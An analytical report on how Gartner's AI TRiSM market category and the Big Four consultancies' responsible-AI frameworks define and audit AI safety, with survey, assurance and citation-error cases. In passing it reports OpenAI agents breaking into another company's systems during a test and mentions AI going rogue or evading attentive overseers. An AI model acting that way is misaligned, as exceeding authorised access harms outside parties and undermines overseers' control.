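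Gartner analyst Wam Voster expects the cause to be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". He also warns that modern models are so complex that even their developers cannot always predict the effect of a small configuration change. Gartner advises security chiefs to install an override that only authorised operators can use, test updates on a full digital copy of the system, and monitor changes so that staff can reverse them. It also calls for national teams to respond to AI incidents.

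Gartner therefore does consider catastrophe. A long national blackout could easily exceed the lower of OpenAI's two limits for catastrophic harm. The prediction also covers a risk that the laboratories' capability thresholds miss, since the AI that balances a power network might be a small forecasting model with no dangerous abilities. But the risk comes from how the AI is deployed, and the remedies are those of product safety. Gartner put the prediction in its research on industrial systems and did not mention AI TRiSM in the announcement, so a buyer who knew only the product category might never come across it.

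The prediction will also be hard to score because Gartner gives no probability and does not define how much of a country's infrastructure must stop, or for how long.

### How a category reaches a shortlist

Large companies rarely buy complicated software and cannot easily judge it beforehand, so they are receptive to analysts. Pollock and Williams, in *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, studied how this works at Gartner. They attended industry events, interviewed vendors and IT managers, and read hundreds of emails from one manager's account over a year.

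Gartner's Magic Quadrant is a chart that compares vendors in a market. A vendor's height on the chart shows its "ability to execute", and its position from left to right shows its "completeness of vision". Gartner calls vendors in the top right quadrant "leaders".

The chart affected buying partly by changing buyers' criteria. At one conference, a Gartner analyst told IT managers that products had become too similar to compare on functions alone, and that a vendor's vision and ability to execute should make up about half of their criteria. Vendors then worked to do well on those measures. One marketing director said that applications for a place on the chart ran to about 50 pages, covering topics from strategy to technical design. Pollock and Williams conclude that vendors were changing themselves to fit the chart, as well as describing themselves in its terms.

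Customers used the ranking too. The researchers read the emails of a manager they call Sergio, who was installing software from a vendor with a poor score for execution. He told the vendor that Gartner was watching his project, and the vendor sent highly capable staff to help finish it on time. Sergio could use the score without believing it. In one email he reminded the vendor that his peers would know Gartner's comments, "though whether we would agree with them is something else!" Other customers were more critical. An IT director who had led a group of the vendor's users complained that the analyst had never called him.

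This is detailed evidence of how a ranking can influence people, but it comes mainly from one market and one unusually active manager, well before generative AI. It cannot show how often rankings decide a purchase. An anecdote also suggests Gartner's reach. A former manager at Lancaster University, who reviewed a later book by Pollock and Williams for LSE, had taken a while to realise that the "Gartner" people kept mentioning was a company and not a colleague.

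Gartner has covered AI TRiSM in Market Guides rather than a Magic Quadrant. A Market Guide defines a market and names representative vendors without ranking them, so a vendor cannot use it to show that its product is better than a competitor's, but it can advertise that it is included. Lasso Security, for example, told readers that its listing placed it in a "select group". *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)* says that companies routinely use these Guides to write requests for proposals, the documents that invite vendors to bid. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a survey result, but it fits what Pollock and Williams saw. A required feature in a Guide can become a line in a purchasing questionnaire, and a vendor without that feature may not make the shortlist.

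Vendors have a strong incentive to adopt Gartner's vocabulary. Holistic AI's *What are Guardian Agents?* says that guardian agents power every part of the company's platform and calls some of them "sentinels", a term Gartner also uses. Mindgard, known for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, has a page that matches its product to all four TRiSM layers. The page also reports Gartner's finding that no single vendor covers every AI risk.

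The boundaries of a category may depend more on clients than on technology. Pollock, Williams and D'Adderio (2022), in *Figuring out IT markets*, found that the three biggest analyst firms promote categories that clients find valuable and change or drop those that lose attention. According to an article on OUPblog, Gartner analysts split "social software" into three markets because its Magic Quadrant looked too cluttered. Elizabeth Pontikes, who analysed every electronic Magic Quadrant from 1999 onwards, puts more weight on vendors. In her view, as summarised in Influencer Relations' *Understanding how analysts’ categories shift*, Gartner borrows terms that vendors already use.

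On either account, catastrophic risk from frontier models is unlikely to get its own category. Few of the organisations surveyed for Stanford HAI considered national security a relevant AI risk, so clients probably rarely ask about weapons or loss of control. Software vendors also have no product that would remove a dangerous ability from someone else's model.

### What the forecasts measure

Gartner's predictions help to sell the category, and vendors repeat them widely. In 2022, Gartner predicted that by 2026, organisations that put AI transparency, trust and security into practice would see a 50% improvement in their models' adoption, business goals and user acceptance. Gartner (2023) repeated the figure, but neither version gives a baseline or a method.

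If a company uses 40 of its 100 models, Gartner's predicted 50% improvement in adoption might mean using 60 models, or 90 if Gartner meant 50 percentage points. It is also unclear how to combine adoption with user acceptance in a single figure. Even a clear result would need a fair comparison, because companies that manage their AI carefully may be better run in other ways. ITPro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* did not address these problems and reported the prediction as something Gartner had "found".

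Another much-quoted forecast in the 2025 Guide is that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions will come from internal violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks. These violations include sharing too much information, unacceptable use and the "misguided AI behavior" mentioned above. Palo Alto Networks quotes the forecast and then states as fact that most unauthorised AI activity already comes from internal misuse.

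The result depends heavily on how one classifies the AI's own mistakes. Suppose that out of 100 unauthorised transactions, employees cause 50, an AI system acting wrongly causes 35 and attackers cause 15. If the AI's mistakes count as internal violations, the internal share is 85% and the forecast is correct, but if they have their own category, the employees' share is only 50%. Counting transactions also ignores how harmful each one is, and may miss successful attackers, who try to avoid detection. The forecast may still be right about what a security team sees most often, and it is a useful reminder to fix access to files before worrying about hackers, but it gives little indication of where the worst losses will come from.

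Gartner has also changed its forecast for guardian agents. In June 2025 it predicted that they would make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. Eight months later, the Guide put their share at 6% or more. If the whole market is worth $52.6 billion, the Guide's outside estimate, the earlier forecast implies $5.3 billion to $7.9 billion a year and the later one about $3.2 billion.

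Nobody knew precisely how many companies were using agents. A Gartner survey of 2,501 technology executives in May and June 2025 found that 17% had deployed them. In a Gartner webinar poll of 147 IT leaders in May 2025, 28% had. A 2025 survey of security chiefs by the investment firm Team8 put the figure at nearly 70%. The respondents differed, and the surveys may have used different definitions of "agent".

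*The Business of Expectations*, by Pollock and Williams, compares how analysts have to answer for their predictions. A market forecast such as the 6% share is specific enough to check in 2030. The 50% forecast reaches its deadline this month, but anyone checking it would first have to decide what it meant.

### Why a buyer might want the category anyway

Gartner's argument for AI TRiSM, which does not depend on these numbers, is that companies often think about governance only after a system is in use, and then rely on written policies and training. Software can block staff from pasting a client's records into a chatbot, which a written policy can only forbid. It can also check answers that the policy's writers did not foresee.

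This argument is strong for deployment-level risks. Consultancies' principles may call for fairness and accountability, while AI TRiSM sets out tasks that a company can budget for and assign to a team, such as making a catalogue, restricting access to data and inspecting requests. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM* adds that a common framework helps separate security and risk teams work together, although IBM sells products to both. Gartner also advises companies to stay independent of any single AI provider and to use guardians that work across providers, because each cloud company's safeguards cover only its own systems. A company that can switch providers can more easily demand information from them.

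The drawback is that a buyer may assume that buying the listed products is all the company needs to do. *Gartner AI TRiSM*, by the practitioner who also took notes on the guardian agents Guide, distinguishes frameworks, which define what a company should do, from market categories, which "define what you should buy". Asking a laboratory what dangerous abilities its model has and how it tested its safeguards, for example, costs almost nothing and requires no product.

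The answers would fit in the category's AI governance layer, which already collects model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) and gives each system a risk score. The pharmacy chain could add the laboratory's latest risk report to its catalogue entry for the chatbot and read the report before renewing the contract.

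## The responsible AI frameworks of the large consultancies

The large consultancies sell companies help with writing AI policies, which software can then enforce. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four" accounting firms, audit most of the world's largest listed companies and also advise businesses on technology. Each publishes a framework for "responsible", "trusted" or "trustworthy" AI and charges clients for help applying it.

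The frameworks start from lists of principles. Deloitte's list below comes from the Deloitte AI Institute's *Trustworthy AI—on a + note* (2021), and EY's comes from its *Responsible AI principles* (2024). KPMG (2026) revised its ten "ethical pillars" in April. PwC's eight principles are part of a policy on the firm's own use of AI, including in its work for clients.

| Firm | Principles |
|---|---|
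| Deloitte | Transparent and explainable; fair and impartial; robust and reliable; safe and secure; responsible and accountable; respectful of privacy |
| EY | Accountability; data protection; reliability; security; transparency; explainability; fairness; compliance; sustainability |
| KPMG | Sustainability; fairness; safety; transparency; accountability; explainability; reliability; data; privacy; security |
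| PwC | Legal compliance; fairness and ethical use; privacy and data protection; security and safety; transparency and explainability; reliability and quality; oversight and accountability; innovation with integrity |

The lists differ mainly in how they treat safety. KPMG gives it a pillar of its own, Deloitte and PwC pair it with security, and EY has no safety principle. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) similarly includes "safety, security, and robustness" as one of seven dimensions in *There are four distinct stages of RAI maturity*. McKinsey's five dimensions, such as strategy and governance, instead describe how a company organises itself and do not specify what qualities its AI should have.

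### Four definitions of safety

KPMG has the broadest definition. It wants companies to manage AI in a way that "safeguards against harm to people, business, property and societal well-being". An older version, on the *Trusted AI* page of KPMG's American site, covers only people, businesses and property. Adding societal well-being makes it clearer that an outbreak among people who never dealt with KPMG's client would be a safety matter. KPMG does not say how much harm would be unacceptable.

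EY defines AI safety within its security principle. Under "defined conditions", an AI system should not put people's lives, their health or the environment in danger, whether "deliberately or through accidental negligence". This is close to what engineers mean by product safety. The definition applies to outsiders as much as customers, and is the only one of the four to mention deliberate harm.

However, the phrase "defined conditions" narrows EY's definition. For the pharmacy chain's chatbot, those conditions might be customers asking about orders and medicines. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, it fails the definition. But if a visitor tricks it into explaining how to make a virus, that happens outside the defined conditions, so the chatbot could arguably still count as safe. EY covers such tricks under security, where its example is an attacker who makes an AI system promote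 hate speech or incite violence.

Deloitte's definition is less clear. When it announced the framework in 2020, Deloitte asked companies to protect AI from "risks, including cybersecurity risks, that could lead to physical and/or digital harm". A year later, the Deloitte AI Institute asked about "external, internal, and even physical risks" and told organisations to build systems that can withstand known and unknown risks. Its examples come from ordinary IT security. One company automates hospital paperwork using software the hospital already has, and another encrypts its facial recognition data.

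Deloitte's newer page, *Our joint capabilities. Your trustworthy AI*, has seven dimensions because it separates social responsibility from accountability. It lists questions for clients under each dimension. The security questions cover likely attacks, penetration tests (in which hired testers try to break in) and who has access to the system. But the sentence that introduces them is about inclusive access, and the same sentence introduces the fairness questions. This looks like a copying mistake, and it leaves the page without a definition of safety.

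Deloitte also has five principles for the technology it creates and uses itself, set out in its *Ethical technology guiding principles* (2025). None of them is on safety. The word "safety" appears once, where Deloitte puts "safety and security ahead of ease of access" to keep unauthorised users away from data.

PwC promises to consider "technical and operational risks of AI, including unauthorised access, manipulation, or misuse". These are mostly things people do to or with an AI system. PwC then says its safeguards support "safe and responsible use" but doesn't explain what safe use is.

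| | Deloitte | EY | KPMG | PwC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what safety protects | Mainly the AI system | Human life, health and the environment | People, business, property and society | Not stated |
| Harms in the definition | Physical and digital harm | Danger to life, health or the environment | Any harm | Unauthorised access, manipulation, misuse |
| Harm to outsiders | Not mentioned | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
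| Misuse for weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The last two rows would have looked different for PwC a few years ago. PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019) warned of physical dangers up to "mass annihilation by autonomous weapons" and said that AI must above all be safe for the people it affects, including those who are only subject to its decisions. Axente and Golbin's *Ethical AI* (2021) condensed more than 200 principles from over 90 organisations into ten for PwC. The safety principle was to build AI that does not threaten "people's physical safety or mental integrity".

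Another PwC page goes further, listing risks that include AI going "rogue", an inability to control malevolent AI, the spread of autonomous weapons, and the concentration of power in one or a few companies. The page also presents a toolkit with five dimensions: governance, explainability, fairness, robustness and security, and ethics and regulation. The robustness and security dimension comes closest to addressing rogue AI, since it covers whether a client's AI will behave as intended. However, the services PwC offers there are finding weaknesses in models, assessing the safety of systems and monitoring performance over time. PwC's consultants evidently knew about catastrophic risks but had few services to sell that addressed them.

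### From a principle to a control

A principle such as KPMG's safety pillar is too general for an auditor to check. KPMG's *Deploying trustworthy AI*, a guide for risk, compliance, legal and technology leaders, breaks each of the ten pillars into categories of risk and each category into specific risks, and it gives sample controls for each risk.

One of the safety pillar's two categories is a poor response to safety threats that AI creates or worsens. The sample controls include having authorised staff periodically review some of the decisions AI made alone in response to threats, and using software to look for signs of attack. Other checks screen for harmful or invented content.

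The second category is "Threat to Humans". KPMG describes it as the possibility that AI is "leveraged or misused as a threat to human life and well-being", which would include using AI to make a virus. But the only specific risk under this heading is that people may not know AI is in use, or may not oversee it properly, and so cannot override or correct its decisions. KPMG suggests two controls, a policy on disclosing deepfakes and other AI-generated content and a team of human moderators who answer reports of misuse or wrong outputs and reverse bad decisions.

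These controls would help a customer whom a chatbot had misled. They would do very little to stop someone trying to make a weapon, because that person is unlikely to report the chatbot to a moderator. The specific risk that worries KPMG is that people won't pay attention, while the laboratories' idea of loss of control also includes a model that evades attentive people.

KPMG calls the guide illustrative and incomplete, and tells readers to combine it with their existing rules on security, privacy and suppliers. But a company that copied both controls into its risk register could still mark "Threat to Humans" as dealt with, and an auditor who checked only whether the controls worked would accept this.

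Some of KPMG's examples are specific enough to audit. In one, the owner of an AI system reviews a sample of its outputs every quarter, resolves discrepancies within five business days, and withdraws the system immediately if one is major. KPMG leaves the sample size to the client, and a small sample can easily miss rare but dangerous errors.

Three in every thousand of the pharmacy chatbot's answers recommend a dangerous dose. If the reviewer reads 100 answers at random, the chance that none of them is dangerous is 0.997 to the power of 100, or about 74%. The review would miss the problem about three times out of four, even if the reviewer followed the control exactly. The reviewer would need to read about 1,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one.

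### EY's review of a biopharmaceutical company

EY has described how it applied its framework to a client, an unnamed global biopharmaceutical company. According to EY's *How a global biopharma became a leader in ethical AI*, the company had already assessed its own AI processes and found several gaps. It also wanted to prepare for the EU AI Act, which was not yet law. EY's *How can you make today's AI ready for tomorrow's regulations?* explains that the Act would make boards responsible for governing AI, and that the company might also have to comply with other countries' rules.

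EY's team included digital ethicists, IT risk specialists and data scientists. They applied EY's framework on top of a template the client had already made, interviewed key people and read the relevant documents. EY says the team assessed how well the client had reduced risks at each stage, from choosing a problem for AI to solve to monitoring the finished system.

The team then checked whether the company had followed its own responsible AI principles in a sample of important projects. The sample included projects on forecasting, early disease detection, and tracking adverse events (harmful reactions to medicines). BCF Career's *Implementing Ethical AI use in biopharma* (2023), a short summary of the case, reports that the review found gaps and led to a set of minimum requirements for AI.

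Reviewing individual projects was a more serious exercise than filling in a questionnaire. If a system for tracking adverse drug events misses a pattern, a dangerous drug may stay on sale, so checking that project could protect patients. The reviews also gave EY a chance to notice where practice differed from policy.

The team assessed projects against the client's principles and EY's framework, which limited what the review could find. EY's nine principles do not mention weapons or a model escaping control, so a project could do well on all nine and still involve a dangerous ability. None of the three projects that EY names involves designing new molecules with AI, which is probably where a drug company's work comes closest to the AI laboratories' concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

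The review covered AI that the client had developed and deployed. An outside model's abilities would matter to such a review mainly where they affected one of the client's projects. EY wrote the case study to promote its services, and because the client is anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether the new minimum requirements made any product safer.

### Twelve themes in the firms' writing

These documents might be unrepresentative of what the Big Four publish about AI. Bruno and Skoglund (2024), in *Analyzing the themes of Artificial Intelligence as framed by the Big Four*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, took a wider sample. They searched the firms' global websites for documents in English from 2021 to 2024 and kept 66 after discarding those that were superficial, purely promotional or only mentioned AI in passing.

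Bruno and Skoglund then made lists of keywords, partly using ChatGPT, for five topics: benefits, risks and challenges, employees' interaction with AI, ethics, and regulation. A program calculated what share of each document's words were keywords for each topic. They kept the five highest-scoring documents per topic, 25 in total, with eight from EY, eight from PwC, five from KPMG and four from Deloitte. They read these documents, labelled the interesting passages and grouped the labels into twelve themes.

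Six of the themes are about what a business can gain from AI: adoption and investments, competitive advantage, AI's transformative role, innovation, productivity and efficiency, and benefits for risk management. The other six are ethical considerations, cybersecurity and data privacy, data quality, governance and compliance, employees' interaction with AI, and the regulatory landscape.

The themes do not include safety, physical harm, weapons or loss of control. The ethics theme mainly covers transparency, accountability and trust. Bruno and Skoglund warn that the firms may play down or omit important factors because they are profit-driven.

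The method probably misses some exceptions. The program scored documents by their share of keywords, so a 1,000-word article with 30 keywords about risk (3%) would rank above a 10,000-word report with 200 (2%), although the report contains far more about risk. A single warning about weapons would also go unnoticed within a broader theme. PwC's 2019 guide contains such a warning but was too old for the sample. The thesis is therefore better evidence of what the firms emphasise than of everything they have written, and it predates most of their advice on AI agents.

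### Which risks executives can report

Consultancies also survey executives about AI, and the results depend on which answers people can choose. The most useful recent survey here is the one McKinsey ran with Stanford HAI, because it asked about risks by name. The options included national security, which few organisations considered relevant.

The survey's timing may have affected those answers. MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, dates the survey to December 2025 and January 2026. The executives therefore answered before the "Mythos episode", which concerned a powerful Anthropic model. MUFG wrote in the same April issue that the episode had "crystallized fears about frontier cyber-offensive capabilities".

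Many of the other surveys ask how companies manage AI, and leave out which dangers they see. PwC (2025) asked 310 American business leaders to choose up to three of the biggest barriers to putting responsible AI into practice. They could choose:

- difficulty turning principles into processes that work at scale
- cultural resistance to change
- limited budget or resources
- a lack of tools
- unclear ownership
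- limited support from executives
- something else
- unsure

All of the named barriers are inside the company. An executive who thought the biggest obstacle was that no customer can check what a frontier model can do would have had to choose "something else", the option for every unlisted answer.

PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026) asked companies who has the main responsibility for responsible AI. Data and AI teams had it in 28% of companies, several departments shared it in another 28%, IT or engineering had it in 21%, and legal or compliance in 12%. The survey also asked how effective companies were at various responsible AI practices. PwC Ireland's announcement, *Responsible AI practices are still in their infancy in Ireland* (2026), reported that most Irish companies were not fully prepared for the EU AI Act. These answers would be useful to a firm selling governance advice, but they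 contain little about which harms the respondents worry about.

Vague wording also lets respondents with different concerns give the same answer. EY reports that 67% of business leaders want more work on the "social, ethical and criminal risks" of AI. A banker worried about fraud and a hospital director worried about bioterrorism could both agree with that. AIwire (2024) reports a Deloitte survey in which 78% of respondents put "safe and secure" among their top three ethical principles for technology. AIwire headed this finding "Safety first", but a respondent who cared only about hackers could have chosen that option.

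Surveys of employees can reveal problems that executives don't see. ITWeb's *Building trust in AI* (2026) cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to public tools. Two-thirds relied on AI's output without checking it, and 56% said AI errors had affected their work. These are deployment-level risks, and the figures suggest the consultancies are right that they are common.

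In a 2019 PwC survey, 39% of respondents who used AI at scale were only "somewhat" sure they knew how to stop it if it went wrong. This question is closer to the laboratories' concerns, and it is probably more relevant now that companies use AI agents.

### Safety as a way to adopt AI faster

One criticism of these frameworks is that they treat safety mainly as something a company needs in order to adopt AI quickly. The firms' own words provide plenty of evidence for this. KPMG's framework is subtitled "Accelerating the value of AI with confidence", and a sales sheet for its AI services offers clients a "sustainable competitive advantage" (KPMG, 2026). PwC's *Responsible AI* says that for most organisations "stepping back isn't an option". In the Middle East, PwC says its approach will let clients "accelerate innovation and realise their AI vision".

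Deloitte's AI Institute recommends seeing trustworthy AI as a competitive opportunity instead of a burden. *Trustworthy AI*, a page from Deloitte's Belgian firm, lists faster operations, innovation, higher adoption, customer satisfaction, brand reputation and compliance as benefits, but not preventing injuries. EY's document explains why each of its nine principles matters to EY, and for six of them the reasons include protecting its reputation or brand.

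A company that accepts this reasoning will spend on safety only as long as doing so is profitable. Suppose a retailer can afford one of two controls, each costing $1 million. The first reduces wrong answers, so staff use the system more and the company gains $3 million. The second prevents an average of $5 million in harm to strangers, but nobody would trace that harm back to the retailer. The second does more good, but the retailer would choose the first if it based its business case on adoption.

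The firms have a practical reason to argue this way, because they are trying to persuade boards to pay for testing and oversight, and a board may be more willing to pay if it expects a return. Much of what makes AI profitable, such as accuracy and resistance to attack, also protects people. The frameworks also do not always favour going ahead. KPMG's sample controls include withdrawing a faulty system, and its sustainability pillar includes considering whether a system's purpose justifies using it at all.

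The firms' documents also contain a partial reply, which is that a client can govern only what it controls. EY says a company has a duty to respond to incidents only when they involve AI that it "owns, builds or uses", and asks it to prepare for future harms "within reason". KPMG tells readers to choose controls according to whether they built or bought the system. In *Building Trustworthy Generative AI*, the Deloitte AI Institute accepts that not every dimension of its framework matters for every deployment. PwC's Middle East firm matches a client's defences to the level of risk the client has chosen to accept.

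This reply is convincing about the model itself. A framework that required the pharmacy chain to change a laboratory's model would be useless, and it would be wasteful for every retailer to repeat a laboratory's weapons tests.

The reply is weaker when applied to suppliers, because companies do control whom they buy from. KPMG's guide recommends exit plans for moving to another provider, and PwC suggests asking whether outside AI tools meet the client's standards. A client could use both to pressure a laboratory with poor safeguards, but it would first need a standard that mentions those safeguards, and the four firms' definitions of safety do not include one.

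In 2021, the Deloitte AI Institute gave another reason to focus on the client. It wrote that AI tools "have no agency" and that the company using them must therefore make them trustworthy. People should remain responsible for the AI they use. But a client can no longer assume that an AI system will do only what its designers and users intended, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems during a test.

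Consultancies are better placed than most of their clients to question AI laboratories. Deloitte says it serves nearly 90% of the Fortune Global 500, so its advisers could put one set of questions to a laboratory on behalf of hundreds of large customers. KPMG has a global alliance with Anthropic and has built Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into the platform it uses for client work. It could presumably ask Anthropic directly about Claude's dangerous abilities, although it now also has a commercial interest in the answer.

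## Consultancies as sellers, users and auditors of AI

KPMG's alliance with Anthropic is one of several that large consultancies have made with AI laboratories since 2025. The firms that advise companies on responsible AI now also install AI for them and use it in their own work, and they have begun to offer independent checks on it.

### Three ways to earn from one chatbot

The pharmacy chain could hire the same accounting firm for three separate jobs. The firm could connect the laboratory's model to the chain's ordering system (installation), then write a policy on what the chatbot may discuss (risk advice), and later report on whether the chain's controls work (assurance). McKinsey, BCG and other consultancies that are not accounting firms mainly compete for the first two.

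The alliances mostly concern installing AI and the firms' own use of it. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership with Deloitte to make Claude available to more than 470,000 Deloitte staff. In February 2026 OpenAI announced multi-year partnerships with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture and Capgemini in *Introducing Frontier Alliances*. The four firms are building teams that OpenAI will certify, and OpenAI will share its plans with the firms and give them access to its researchers.

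According to Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026), KPMG's May 2026 deal will give all 276,000 of its staff access to Claude and make KPMG a preferred consultancy for installing it in companies that private equity firms own. KPMG (2026) called the alliance exclusive, but its executives told Fortune that it was not, and that KPMG's alliances with Microsoft and Google would continue (Lichtenberg, *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares*, 2026). PwC announced its own Claude deal in the same week.

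Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the firms earn from each kind of work. EY's AI-related revenue grew by 30% in a year and 15,000 of its staff had worked on client projects, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. Those projects ranged from company-wide AI transformations to governance frameworks, so the figures combine installing AI with advising on its risks.

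A firm has reason to prefer different frameworks depending on the work it does. A firm that installs AI benefits from a framework that rarely requires clients to stop. A firm that sells advice benefits from broad principles, because clients need help interpreting them. A firm that audits AI needs specific controls it can check, which favours risks that leave records, such as wrong answers and missing approvals. A model's ability to help someone make a virus fits none of these services well. Still, these incentives do not prove why a firm left a risk out, and PwC's older warnings about autonomous weapons show that firms sometimes name dangers they sell no service to address.

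An alliance may also make a consultancy reluctant to criticise its partner. Lichtenberg writes that consultancies need the laboratories, while the laboratories need the consultancies only for now. OpenAI had about 70 engineers who could work at clients' offices, and Anthropic had a similar number, so both relied on consultancies to reach more customers. Steve Corfield, Anthropic's head of partnerships, said that a potential partner should first ask whether Anthropic means what it says about safety. As evidence, he said the company had taken public positions on safety when doing so hurt the company. This is relevant to Anthropic's sincerity, but a consultancy would need test results to know what Claude can do.

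The alliances also benefit clients. A consultancy that has installed the same model in a hundred companies has probably seen failures that a single company would not, which should improve its risk advice.

### What AI assurance covers

By June 2025, Deloitte, EY and PwC were all planning to sell AI assurance, as Kissin reported in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (2025), a Financial Times article. The firms hoped to draw on their reputations as financial auditors, as they had when companies began paying for assurance on environmental and social data. Deloitte audit partner Richard Tedder called AI assurance "critical" to AI adoption.

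PwC's British firm launched "Assurance for AI" soon afterwards. *PwC to provide assurance for AI systems to clients* (2025) describes it as independent assurance over a client's AI controls, meant to give confidence that the client designs, deploys and operates its AI responsibly and in line with regulators' expectations. PwC keeps the service separate from its advisory work, which includes testing and validating AI tools. A client could therefore have an assurance report on its controls and separate test results for the AI itself.

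PwC's Marc Bena said that companies were developing AI products but hesitated over "pressing go", and that independent assurance could give them the confidence to do so. So assurance, like the firms' frameworks, is partly a way to help clients adopt AI.

Accounting firms already have a general standard for this work, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants assurance on its filter for questions about doses. The auditor first needs criteria, for example that the filter misses no more than one such question in 1,000. The auditor then has to understand how the filter works, collect evidence and state a conclusion. To be 95% confident that the filter meets the target, the auditor would need to test about 3,000 such questions and find no misses, because a filter that missed exactly one in 1,000 would still have about a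 5% chance of passing that test (0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05).

The standard also distinguishes "reasonable" assurance from "limited" assurance, for which the auditor does less work. A purchasing department that sees only "independently assured" would not know which kind the supplier had bought.

Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in the UK, told the Financial Times that none of the Big Four was ready to give "complete assurance" over an AI model. He said that models change over time and do not always react the same way, and that an audit firm could face large liabilities if a product it had assured went wrong. Liability gives these firms a much stronger financial reason to be careful when they assure a product than when they publish a list of principles. It also gives them a reason to define the scope narrowly, because a report on one filter is much less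 risky for the auditor than a report on the model behind it.

### Three kinds of assessment

A buyer also needs to know what the assessor examined. EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper produced with the accountancy bodies ACCA and IFAC, divides assessments into three types. The table gives an example of each and applies it to the pharmacy chain.

| Type | What it examines | Example | For the pharmacy chain |
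|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether a company has suitable policies, processes and staff to manage its AI | Checking a company's management of AI against the standard ISO/IEC 42001 | Does someone review the chatbot's answers, and can that person withdraw it? |
| Conformity | Whether an AI system complies with laws, regulations or standards | Checking a high-risk system's documentation and quality management against the EU AI Act | Does the chatbot comply with the rules that apply to it? |
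| Performance | How well a system does its main job | The bias audit that New York City requires for automated hiring tools | How many answers recommend a dangerous dose? |

New York's rule shows how narrow a performance assessment can be. An independent auditor calculates how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool selects 40 out of 100 men and 30 out of 100 women, the audit reports selection rates of 40% and 30%. The audit does not establish whether the tool chooses good employees or leaks applications.

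The three types of assessment overlap. EY points out that an assessment against ISO/IEC 42001 examines governance but also tests conformity with a standard. All three could miss the model's most dangerous abilities. A performance assessment measures a system's core functions, so it might not test whether the pharmacy chain's model can explain how to make a virus. Frontier laboratories, by contrast, test for capability thresholds by looking for things that few of their customers would ever ask a model to do.

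EY uses the word "assessment" because people use "audit" too loosely. It says that in discussions of AI, "audit" can mean any evaluation by a third party, even investigative journalism. People also use "assurance", "certification", "verification" and "benchmark testing" interchangeably. Some assessments end in an explicit opinion, while others only summarise what the assessor did, so a reader may wrongly assume that the assessor reached a conclusion. Vague criteria such as "fairness" make such misunderstandings more likely. A model's behaviour can also change after the assessment.

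Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI* reports a similar complaint from American and Canadian accounting bodies. They warned that technology consultancies and internal audit teams sell or provide "assurance" without necessarily following the professional standards that bind accountants. Kissin likewise found that some of what people called assurance was only light advice or a check against a single law. Accountants would gain business from a stricter definition of assurance, but their complaint seems right, because buyers cannot compare two "audited" products without one.

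### Errors in the firms' own reports

In 2025 and 2026, all of the Big Four faced reports that they had published work with false references or invented facts that appeared to come from AI. These publications included marketing and paid work for governments.

The first case to draw wide attention was a 237-page report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the government's employment department, which published it in July 2025. The report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. He told the Associated Press it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) reported that Deloitte confirmed some references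 were wrong, disclosed in a revised version that it had used Azure OpenAI, and agreed to refund its last payment on the contract. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Anthropic had announced its partnership with Deloitte the day before the department's statement on the report.

A second Deloitte case emerged that November. The Independent, a news outlet in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, found false citations in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care staffing that had cost the province nearly $1.6 million. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, told the outlet that one paper listed under her name "does not exist". Paoli's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (2025) quotes Deloitte Canada's reply that it had used AI only to support a small number of citations and stood by its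 recommendations. But the Independent found that the report had used invented papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If so, Deloitte would have needed other evidence for those conclusions.

EY's Canadian firm withdrew a report on fraud in loyalty schemes in May 2026, after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published an analysis of it. *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (Consulting.ca, 2026) reports that 16 of the 27 references, or 59%, were hallucinated. Information Age reports more than 70%, which probably also counts references to real sources with the wrong details. EY's report valued the whole loyalty market at $200 billion and later gave the same figure for unredeemed points alone. It cited a nonexistent McKinsey report for the second figure, and GPTZero traced that citation to an obscure financial technology blog.

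EY's consultants had used the report to promote their cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin. EY said it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that it had an "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI".

KPMG's case concerned a report on AI itself, an October 2025 study of how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. In June 2026 GPTZero reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that only five of the study's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Of the rest, 28 had altered titles or other false details, and 12 were too vague to match to any source. Some of the examples were also wrong. KPMG cited a Dutch telecoms company as a user of AI agents, but the "agents" in the source were human employees.

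UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that a KPMG report had described their use of AI wrongly. KPMG removed the report and began an investigation, as Constantin reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said* (2026). GPTZero inferred from the pattern of errors that KPMG had used an AI tool to produce the citations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system was involved or how much it wrote. GPTZero sells a tool for finding such errors and benefits from the publicity, but the organisations' denials do not depend on its software.

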